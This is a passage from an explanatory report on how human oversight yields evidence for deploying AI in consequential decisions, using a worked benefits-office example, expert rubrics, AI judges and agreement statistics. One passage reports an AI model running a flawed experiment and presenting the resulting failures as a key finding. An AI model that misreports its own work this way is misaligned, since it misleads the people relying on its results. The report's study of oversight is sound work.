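# Human oversight as evidence for deploying AI in consequential decisions: what it measures and how it is captured

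## What counts as human oversight, and what can it show that a model test cannot?

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people assigned to monitor the system and intervene where needed to reduce harm. It matters most for consequential decisions, those that materially affect a person's health, liberty, income, work, education or rights. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples. Colorado's new statute on automated decisions covers similar areas, which Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the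 statute applies to tools that "materially influence" such decisions, from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it.

An AI system used in consequential decisions usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds or supplies it and a deployer that uses it in its own work. A software firm that sells a claims-assessment tool is a provider, and the welfare office that buys the tool is a deployer. The provider can test its model on cases with known answers and report the share it got right, but the welfare office needs to know how the tool will perform on its own claims when its own caseworkers use it. Deployment evidence is the set of findings an organisation uses to decide whether, where and under what conditions to use an AI system. Human oversight can supply much of that evidence, provided someone measures it.

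### What overseers do, and how well they can do it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate" activity by people, meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Deliberate oversight requires an organisation to assign the role, train people for it and include it in the workflow, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake doesn't count. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

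Human oversight can include both checking individual cases and monitoring a system over time. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is overseeing the system, and so is a developer who watches months of results for signs that accuracy is falling. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues use two common labels: a human "in the loop" approves the AI's output, while a human "on the loop" monitors the process and can step in. The reviewer, who checks an AI output and can change it before it takes effect, has the most direct control over a single decision.

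Gaube and colleagues rank types of effective oversight by how much they demand of people. The least demanding is handover, in which a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the EDPS briefing's welfare office example, the system would alert a caseworker and transfer the case when a claimant's income records conflict with their declared income. The briefing also warns against assuming this will happen, because many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits and have no mechanism for transferring a case.

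Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to notice mistakes without any warning from the system, but it can work. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (made-up or baseless statements) in 6.5% of the responses of AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most hallucinations, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

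The top grade is synergy, where people and AI together perform better than either would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations of human and AI did better than the human alone (a standardised difference of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (−0.23). The report identifies relative skill as the decisive factor. Combining the two improved performance where the human was stronger (+0.46) and reduced it, compared with the AI alone, where the AI was stronger (−0.54).

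More recent experiments fit that pattern only partly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used tasks on which the AI led human raters by about 19 percentage points. The best of several ways of combining them reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. But in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed the model alone, even though its 71% accuracy was already above the human average. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. So synergy is possible when the AI is stronger than the people working with it, but a deployer has no grounds for assuming it without a test.

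### The model, the output, the decision and the effect

A deployer can test four things: the model alone, on prepared cases; the model's output on a real case, based on whatever information staff enter; the decision that stands after a person has reviewed that output; and the effect on the people concerned, such as whether patients recover or eligible families get paid. Good results at one of these points often don't lead to good results at the next.

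*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy is lost when people use it to make decisions. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and asked to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from a large language model (LLM), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in only about 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants who used an LLM included a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

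Tests without real users would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated participants did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results. The participants were members of the public acting out a scenario, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how trained caseworkers would perform. But the study does show that people can make poor decisions with a model that performs almost perfectly alone.

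*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomised 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant built into the medical record. The assistant checked what the officer had entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs attached to red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The same panel judged the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow that advice to be clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

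Treatment failure within 14 days (unresolved symptoms, an unplanned escalation of care or a safety event) occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible. They also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of the officers who had the assistant. A reader could not have predicted the effect on patients from the 91.8% alone, which would have led them to expect a clear success, or from the 28.4% alone, which might have led them to expect harm.

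### Four kinds of evidence from oversight

Human oversight yields four kinds of evidence, mostly about the AI's outputs and the decisions people make after reviewing them. The first is expert judgement of how good the AI's answers are. The second is how often people reject the AI's answer and how often they disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts disagreed with each other most when they rated AI responses about suicide and self-harm. The third is the location of uncertainty, meaning the cases in which the AI, the reviewers or both are least likely to be right. The fourth is over-reliance, which occurs when people accept wrong AI advice, especially if they would have been right alone.

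### A benefits office with 1,000 claims

An invented case makes it easier to see how these measures fit together. A benefits office has to decide 1,000 claims, and each has a correct answer, yes or no. An AI system advises on every claim. A reviewer reads the claim and the advice, then decides. Three quantities describe the arrangement:

- a is the probability that the AI's advice is right.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
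- f is the wrong-override rate, the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones.

A claim can end up with the right answer in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left the advice alone, which happens in a share a(1 − f) of all claims, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which happens in a share (1 − a)c. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right one. Adding the two shares gives

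final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and they spoil 2% of its correct answers. Then final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.942, or 94.2%. In claims:

| AI advice | Claims | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 942 | 58 |

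A model test measures only a, the AI's accuracy. The office would learn from it that the AI will give wrong advice on 100 claims in 1,000, but not how many of those claims will end in a wrong decision. If reviewers approve everything, c and f are both zero and final accuracy stays at 90%. If they correct 30% of the AI's errors (c) and change 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones (f), final accuracy falls to 88.5%, which is lower than if the office had accepted all the AI's advice without review.

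Review raises accuracy only when it removes more errors than it adds, which means (1 − a)c must be greater than af. At 90% accuracy, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the wrong-override rate, and the condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the same reviewers checked a system that is right 99% of the time, then in 1,000 claims they would correct about 6 errors and wrongly override about 20 correct answers, lowering accuracy from 99% to 97.6%. In practice c and f would probably shift too, since people behave differently when errors are rare. Still, this is one simple way that adding a human to a stronger AI can worsen results, as it did in the meta-analysis.

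The 94.2% figure also doesn't establish synergy, because the formula leaves out how well caseworkers would do without AI. If they would get 92% of claims right unaided, the combination beats both the AI and the humans, but if they would get 95%, they would be more accurate without the system.

The benefits office reviews every claim, which is too expensive for many deployers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent calculation for AI agents whose less confident results go to a human while the rest are accepted without review. Overall reliability is then the share of cases accepted (the paper's c, which stands for coverage, not the catch rate) times the accuracy of those cases, plus the share reviewed times the success rate of review. In a test on 750 clinical audit cases, two agents were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own. Those scores would not have shown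 a buyer that, to reach a reliability target of 76%, the first agent needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method, which lets an evaluator assume how often human review succeeds instead of measuring it. An agent assessed that way qualifies only if the assumption holds, so they suggest stating the lowest rate of review success at which it would still pass, which at least gives the deployer a figure to check.

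### Why a reviewer's presence proves little

In the benefits office, oversight is both a safeguard and a source of evidence. It gets the right decision for 60 claimants who would otherwise have got the wrong one. The record of what reviewers changed, once somebody has checked it, also shows how the AI and the reviewers are performing. An office whose reviewers catch nothing can have the same job titles, procedures and approval button, and it looks just as safe from the outside.

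Real welfare agencies have been in roughly that position. The EDPS briefing describes a profiling algorithm that Poland's employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system generated debt notices by comparing tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy and passed the notices through without proper review.

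*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that can help diagnose such failures. It argues that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, including the ability to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. Polish advisers often lacked the power and the knowledge. Robodebt staff had the power on paper, but their targets gave them intentions that didn't fit the role. The conditions are useful for designing a review process, but an office could check off all four and still not know whether its reviewers catch 60% of errors or 10%.

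Rules that require oversight have tended to leave that gap open. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that policies reject rubber-stamping but set no standard for judging whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an "illusion of control", and that the individual reviewer may then be blamed for failures. The most direct measure of oversight that Langer and colleagues list is a comparison of performance with and without it, which for the benefits office means comparing 94.2% with 90%.

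To make that comparison, the office needs a reference answer for each claim it checks, so that it can mark both the advice and the final decision. Appeals will supply some of these answers, but mostly for refused claimants who contested the decision; a claimant whom the office wrongly approved has little reason to complain. For the remaining claims, the office will usually have to ask people who know the rules well to judge them afresh.

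## How is expert judgement of AI outputs collected?

Before asking experts for reference answers and for verdicts on the AI's advice, the benefits office has to decide which claims to show them, which experts to use, what they should look for, and how much to tell them about where each answer came from. Making any of these decisions carelessly can make the AI look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing the cases

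A random sample is the obvious place to start, because the share of right answers in the sample estimates the share in the whole caseload. But a small sample can miss rare cases. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims come from terminally ill people, for whom special rules apply and a wrong refusal does the most damage. A random sample of 100 claims would contain two of these claims on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

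The office could instead take all 20 and add 80 claims drawn at random from the other 980. Say the experts find the AI's advice right on 12 of the 20 and on 72 of the 80. The raw score of 84 out of 100 is too low as an estimate for the caseload, since a fifth of the sample comes from a group that makes up only 2% of claims. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.894

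That gives an estimated accuracy of 89.4%. The office should also report the 60% separately, because it barely affects the average.

Finding no dangerous mistakes in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. If experts check 100 random outputs and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, roughly one such sample in twenty would contain no dangerous mistakes by chance.

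The test cases should also resemble those the system will handle. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds evaluations of AI answers about the news. The company takes some questions from forums and social media, keeping their messy phrasing. Experts write others to probe for weaknesses, and synthetic questions fill the gaps. Forum AI aims to keep about 65% of the set fixed between rounds so that scores stay comparable, and it keeps the questions secret so that vendors can't tune their models to them. For the benefits office, realistic cases would be claims as staff enter them, including any omissions. Bean and colleagues' medical study shows why tidied-up files could mislead, since accuracy fell when members of the public described the symptoms themselves.

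### Choosing the experts and writing the rubric

An expert in a field may still judge other people's answers poorly. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore give every candidate practice cases, some with agreed scores and some ambiguous, and assess how carefully they reason. They also build panels that span professional and political backgrounds, so that no single group sets the standard. A benefits office could combine senior caseworkers with welfare-rights advisers and people who have heard appeals. If it used only its own managers, they might share the office's mistaken readings of the rules and mark the AI's answers as correct when they contain the same mistakes.

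The experts then need a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain or avoid. Goldfarb and colleagues start with several hundred hours of interviews across different fields, in which senior practitioners judge actual AI outputs and explain their reasons. A small group drafts standards from recurring patterns. Each standard gets a rating scale and a space for the marker to explain the rating, and the group revises the wording until outside experts can apply it consistently. Most of the people who then mark the outputs had no part in writing the standards, which is useful because they must rely on the wording without already knowing what a vague phrase was meant to say.

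Experts can judge AI outputs against one rubric for all cases or a separate rubric for each. HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI published in 2025, uses separate rubrics. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 health conversations. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can gain points for useful advice and lose them for harmful advice. Case-specific criteria let physicians reward what matters in a particular conversation, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but they take far more expert time than a general scale for "accuracy" or "helpfulness".

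Detailed results can show a hospital weaknesses that an average score would hide. Leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case. The models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### Hiding who produced the answer

Experts may mark the same answer differently if they know an AI produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers also randomised whether they told teachers that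 a colleague or an AI had proposed the grade. The teachers then gave their own grades.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.6 points under the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the distance from the fair grade was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but this estimate is imprecise and is consistent with an effect of several tenths of a point in either direction.

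The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons between groups, but the comparisons give the office no reason to think that tech-savvy markers would be unaffected. The checklist also made the fair grade easy to work out. In real work, ambiguity and time pressure might make people rely on the AI more, or think for themselves more.

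In the benefits office, a wrong refusal is the equivalent of a harsh grade. If the office's experts behaved like the Greek teachers, a panel that knew the advice came from an AI would accept some wrong refusals. The office would then overestimate the AI's accuracy and miss errors that leave eligible people without money.

Removing the label would probably not be enough. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off, and those who thought a colleague had proposed it were still 1.4 points off on average, with the checklist in front of them. No group in the experiment saw the exercise without a proposed grade, so we can't tell how much of that error came from the proposal. But the office can easily avoid the problem by having its experts decide each claim before showing them the AI's advice.

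To hide the source from experts, the office also needs to include outputs that didn't come from the AI. It can mix the AI's advice with caseworkers' decisions on the same claims, put everything into one template so that writing style reveals less, and send it all to the same experts. The office then learns how often the AI is right and how it compares with current practice. IZA, a labour economics institute, describes a trial by Arnaud Chevalier, Jakub Orzech and Petar Stankov in which students received feedback from either human graders or older versions of ChatGPT. Neither the students nor the instructors knew the source, and the researchers judged the feedback by how well the students did on their next assignment.

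Blind marking suits a study of the outputs but is the wrong design for a study of the reviewers. In daily work, reviewers will know that the advice comes from an AI, and their reaction to knowing this is part of what the office needs to measure.

### Pass or fail, rubric points, or a comparison

Experts can record their judgements in three main ways. They can accept or reject each output, score it against a rubric, or say whether the AI's work or a person's is better. The method affects how large the difference between two systems appears.

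In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the real tasks, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

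Pass/fail marking would have given both models zero and hidden the 17-point gap between them, but it does show directly whether a result is good enough to use. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho ran an earlier version of the exercise, a task counted as completed only if the researcher would want to use the result. The AI failed every task, which was useful to know but did not show how close it had come or what it still got wrong.

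Rubric points are easy to misread because they show partial progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report an October round in which two earlier models scored highest, with 65% of rubric items met. They call that a failed task, since Epoch would reject or send back such work from a person. A model may earn its points on the easier items, and one serious mistake can outweigh them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The work could still earn points for its other parts, even though that finding should not be acted on.

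The benefits office would face the same problem if it awarded points for summarising the claim, citing the right rule, explaining the decision clearly and reaching the right verdict. Advice that wrongly refused a claim could still get most of the points. One remedy is to make some items compulsory, so that an output that misses any of them fails regardless of its total score.

In a paired comparison, experts see two pieces of work on the same task and say which is better. People often find this easier than giving a score, and comparing AI work with human work ties the result to a standard the deployer already knows. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5%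 of projects when the index came out, and that this share later reached 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

Comparing an AI's outputs with human work doesn't show whether either meets an absolute standard. If caseworkers routinely misapply a rule and the AI copies them, experts can correctly rate the two as equally good even though claimants get the wrong answer. An AI that matches people on prepared tasks may also not match them in the workplace. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of job tasks, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

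For a yes-or-no decision like a benefits claim, pass/fail scoring of the verdict is the natural main measure because it directly gives a, the AI's accuracy. Rubric points are more useful for finding out why advice fails, and paired comparison for deciding whether to replace an existing process. Epoch's 17-point gap is a reason to collect some evidence of this kind on the office's own cases, but it's a weak basis for choosing between the two models because Epoch's tasks are few and specific to its work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and data center research, and that each model attempted each task once without human help.

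### Grading severity

If experts only count errors, a misspelt name counts as much as a wrongly refused claim. They can also grade each error's severity by asking what would happen to the claimant if nobody corrected it. A simple scale might run from no effect to a short delay, then a wrong payment that the office can correct, and finally harm that it cannot undo, such as an eviction.

Suppose the office compares its current system with a rival that makes fewer mistakes, and its experts sort the errors into two grades:

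| System | Wrong advice in 1,000 claims | Minor errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Rival | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The rival is more accurate, at 92% against 90%, but it makes three times as many severe errors. If a severe error counts as much as ten minor ones, the current system has an error score of 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 and the rival 50 + 30 × 10 = 350, so the current system is better. The two would tie if a severe error counted as two minor ones. The experts can say how each error would affect a claimant, but how much more a severe error should count is a value judgement, and the office should take responsibility for it. Publishing the error counts alongside the weighted score lets others apply a different weight.

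Reviewers need to grade the severity of errors separately, even when the AI's verdict is right. For example, an AI might correctly advise refusing a claim but draft a letter that wrongly tells the claimant there is no right of appeal. Some studies instead build a severity threshold into the question, as when the cardiologists who checked AMIE reported "clinically significant" hallucinations. A single threshold makes the result simple to report, but the reader can't tell whether the cases beyond it were slightly bad or dangerous.

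### Settling disputes

Experts will disagree about some cases, so at least two should mark each case without seeing each other's marks. In Goldfarb and colleagues' procedure, a senior expert settles individual disputes, and the team looks for patterns among them. If markers keep disagreeing about the same standard, its wording may be ambiguous or its scale may divide cases in the wrong places, so the team rewrites the standard. Disputes that persist because reasonable experts hold different views go to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it can't agree.

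This produces one reference answer per case, which the office needs to calculate accuracy. It also loses information, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge, because a claim that split the panel four to three is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. The office should therefore keep the original marks and reasons so that it can tell whether an AI fails mostly on cases that split the experts or on cases where they all agreed, since these are different problems.

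### Can an AI judge stand in for the experts?

Experts are expensive, and a panel that takes weeks to mark a few hundred claims can't keep up with a system that changes every month. An AI judge, a model that marks other models' outputs, can mark all of them. In HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote the criteria and a language model checks each answer against them.

Goldfarb and colleagues make the best case for going further. They keep the experts' standards fixed and adjust the AI judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible. They then test the judge on cases they didn't use to adjust it, and measure its performance with F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge finds most of what the experts flagged and flags little else. Their judge scored 0.81 at sorting news sources into six types, 0.97 at spotting state-controlled outlets and 0.86 at deciding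 whether an answer was politically neutral.

They also asked two AI coding agents to build judges of source quality from a short description of the task. At picking out bad sources, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents' judges scored 0.30 and 0.03. This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't arrive at a panel's standards unaided. But some of the expert-guided judge's lead was close to guaranteed, because it had learned the definitions on which the test was based, while the agents were given none of the experts' labels and had one round of revision.

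The most serious objection, from the same experiment, is that accurate labels for the parts of an answer didn't produce a reliable score for the whole, and deployers act on whole answers. When Goldfarb and colleagues compared scores for the sourcing of whole responses, the correlation between the expert-guided judge and the experts was only 0.37, and the judge was off by an average of 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. The alternatives did worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16, but the expert-guided judge still poorly predicted which responses the experts would rank highest or lowest.

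Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets, in which case the judge would faithfully reproduce one panel's opinion. They also acknowledge that they have not yet validated the part of their system that checks factual accuracy. A benefits office most needs to know whether the advice is correct. The paper also has a conflict of interest, because it argues that companies can't credibly evaluate their own work but comes from a company that builds AI judges and is reporting on how well its own judge works.

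Evidence on AI graders from other fields is mixed. RAND, a US research organisation, found that AI graders working from a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria made the AI graders less accurate, so a format that helps human experts may not help a model. Matching non-experts is also a weak standard for consequential decisions. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems, marking more than 750 student essays, agreed with human markers on the degree class only about half the time. The systems often misjudged the best and worst essays. An AI judge with that weakness would be least reliable on the outputs a deployer most needs to catch.

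An imperfect judge can still help if the office measures its mistakes. Suppose the AI's advice is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 claims. An AI judge flags 80% of the wrong advice and, by mistake, 5% of the right advice. It will flag 80 + 45 = 125 claims, which suggests an error rate of 12.5%. If experts have marked a random sample of the same outputs, the office can estimate the 80% and the 5% and correct the result:

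true error rate = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

The correction recovers the total number of wrong outputs but doesn't identify which claims they affect. The judge has still missed 20 wrong outputs and flagged 45 right ones. The correction also becomes inaccurate if the office updates the AI and the new version makes subtler mistakes. If the judge now catches only half of them, it will flag 50 + 45 = 95 claims, and the old correction will give an error rate of 6% when the true rate is still 10%. The office would wrongly conclude that the AI had improved, and would only discover the error by asking its experts to mark a fresh sample.

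## What does it mean when experts disagree with one another?

When two experts independently mark the same claim and reach different verdicts, their disagreement is evidence about the task as well as about them. One of them may be a poor judge, but it's also possible that the file is missing a document or that the rule is vague enough to support both answers, and replacing an expert would not supply the document or clarify the rule.

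To separate the sources of disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Which physician made the judgement explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so little of it came from some physicians being stricter overall than others. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, from how a particular physician reacted to it, or from chance.

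### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements come from slips that an expert would admit once someone pointed them out, such as reading a weekly income as a monthly one. Others come from missing information. If a file doesn't show whether the claimant's partner lives at the same address, each expert has to guess. A case can also be ambiguous even when the file is complete, as when someone is well enough to work in some weeks but not others and the rule depends on whether they can work "regularly".

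Experts may also apply different standards, with one requiring a doctor's letter and another accepting the claimant's own account. Or their values may differ. Two experts who agree on the facts and the rule can still decide a doubtful case differently because they disagree about whether it is worse to refuse an eligible person or to pay an ineligible one.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists insufficient expertise among the causes of disagreement. For example, in a study of heart-attack diagnosis, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists reading the same heart tracings scored 0.40 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five residents, who are still in training, scored 0.09.

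Of the causes that Borgohain and Mariathas could test, missing information has the best support. A separate group of physicians labelled many of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Markers disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where medicine had no clear answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response handled the doubt well. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better case files.

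Experts who apply different standards disagree in a more regular pattern. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, the most lenient expert gave AI responses an average of 4.19 out of 5, while the strictest, who put more emphasis on cultural context and therapeutic engagement, gave 3.64. Averaging their scores would produce a number that reflects neither expert's view of good care.

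The closest parallel to the benefits office is a Swiss study, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ratings of 55 disability claimants by a pool of 40 psychiatrists. For each claimant, one psychiatrist conducted an interview and three others watched the recording. All four independently scored the claimant's limitations from 0 to 4, then judged how much work the person could still do. For claimants with an average limitation score of 1, or "mild", the judgements ranged from 5% to 100% of full capacity.

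The study defined a mild limitation as one that did not affect work capacity, so most of those judgements should have put work capacity at 100%. An average of 1 could hide a severe limitation in one area, but Kunz and colleagues considered such cases very rare and mostly blamed insufficient training for the lower figures. Missing information probably contributed too, since psychiatrists agreed more when the interviewer had asked more about the claimant's work.

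### Telling the causes apart

The office can start by giving the same expert the same claim twice, some weeks apart. An expert who reverses a verdict without new information has either made a mistake or is unsure. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored tumour samples for a protein that helps doctors choose treatment, then scored them again on the second day. They changed 4.1% of their verdicts at one cut-off and 8.6% at another. Because the gap was so short, they may have remembered their earlier scores and so appeared more consistent than they were.

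Repeat rating also gives the office a baseline for disagreement between experts. Suppose each expert reverses 4 verdicts in 100 on a second reading. Two experts with identical standards would then differ on about 4 claims in 100 as well. If they actually differ on 8, inconsistency explains roughly half of the disagreement, and the rest has some other cause. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't make this comparison because no physician had marked the same case twice, and they make it their first priority for future research.

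Recorded reasons can help explain why experts disagree. If both experts write that they had to guess about the partner's address, the office needs a better form. If one cites the lack of a doctor's letter and the other doesn't mention it, they are probably applying different standards. Reasons can also show that agreement is weaker than it looks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI judges and clinicians sometimes agreed that a medical answer was incomplete, but rarely named the same omission.

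Discussion can then test the explanation for a disagreement. Experts will usually correct a slip, but those with different values may still disagree even when they understand each other. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) went through highly contested skin cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive images and only a few to mistakes by the original annotators. The exercise was informal and took considerable time per case.

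Discussion can also be useful for training. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, used experts' discussions of disputed images as feedback for people learning to label them. But people may defer to a senior colleague in a discussion, which is another reason to have them mark each claim independently first.

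### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two experts who grant nearly everything will usually agree even if they choose their few refusals at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

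κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each expert grants and refuses. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose experts A and B mark two sets of 100 claims:

| Set of claims | Both grant | Both refuse | Only A grants | Only B grants | Raw agreement | Kappa |
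|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grants | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Evenly mixed | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.84 |

In the first set, each expert grants 94 claims and refuses 6. By chance they would both grant 0.94 × 0.94 of the claims and both refuse 0.06 × 0.06, so p_e is 0.8836 + 0.0036 = 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. In the second set, each expert grants half the claims, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84.

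Raw agreement is identical in the two sets, with the experts split on eight claims in each. In the first set, at least one expert would refuse 10 claims, and the experts agree on only 2 of those. In the second set, at least one would refuse 54, and they agree on 46. An office worried about wrong refusals should therefore be much less confident in the first set of reference answers.

The same effect appears in real data. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope technique for breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed on whether a specimen was suitable for assessment in 98.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed slightly less often on whether it contained a tumour, in 97.3% of cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.942.

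Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so a fall from one year to the next may only mean that the office received fewer claims that clearly had to be refused. Verbal labels for kappa are only conventions. A value of 0.40 is "fair" in the heart-tracing study but "weak" on a scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use. The office should publish the four counts along with kappa, so that readers can see where the disagreements are.

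Cohen's kappa works for two experts who both mark every case. With a larger panel, where some experts mark only some of the claims, the office can use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

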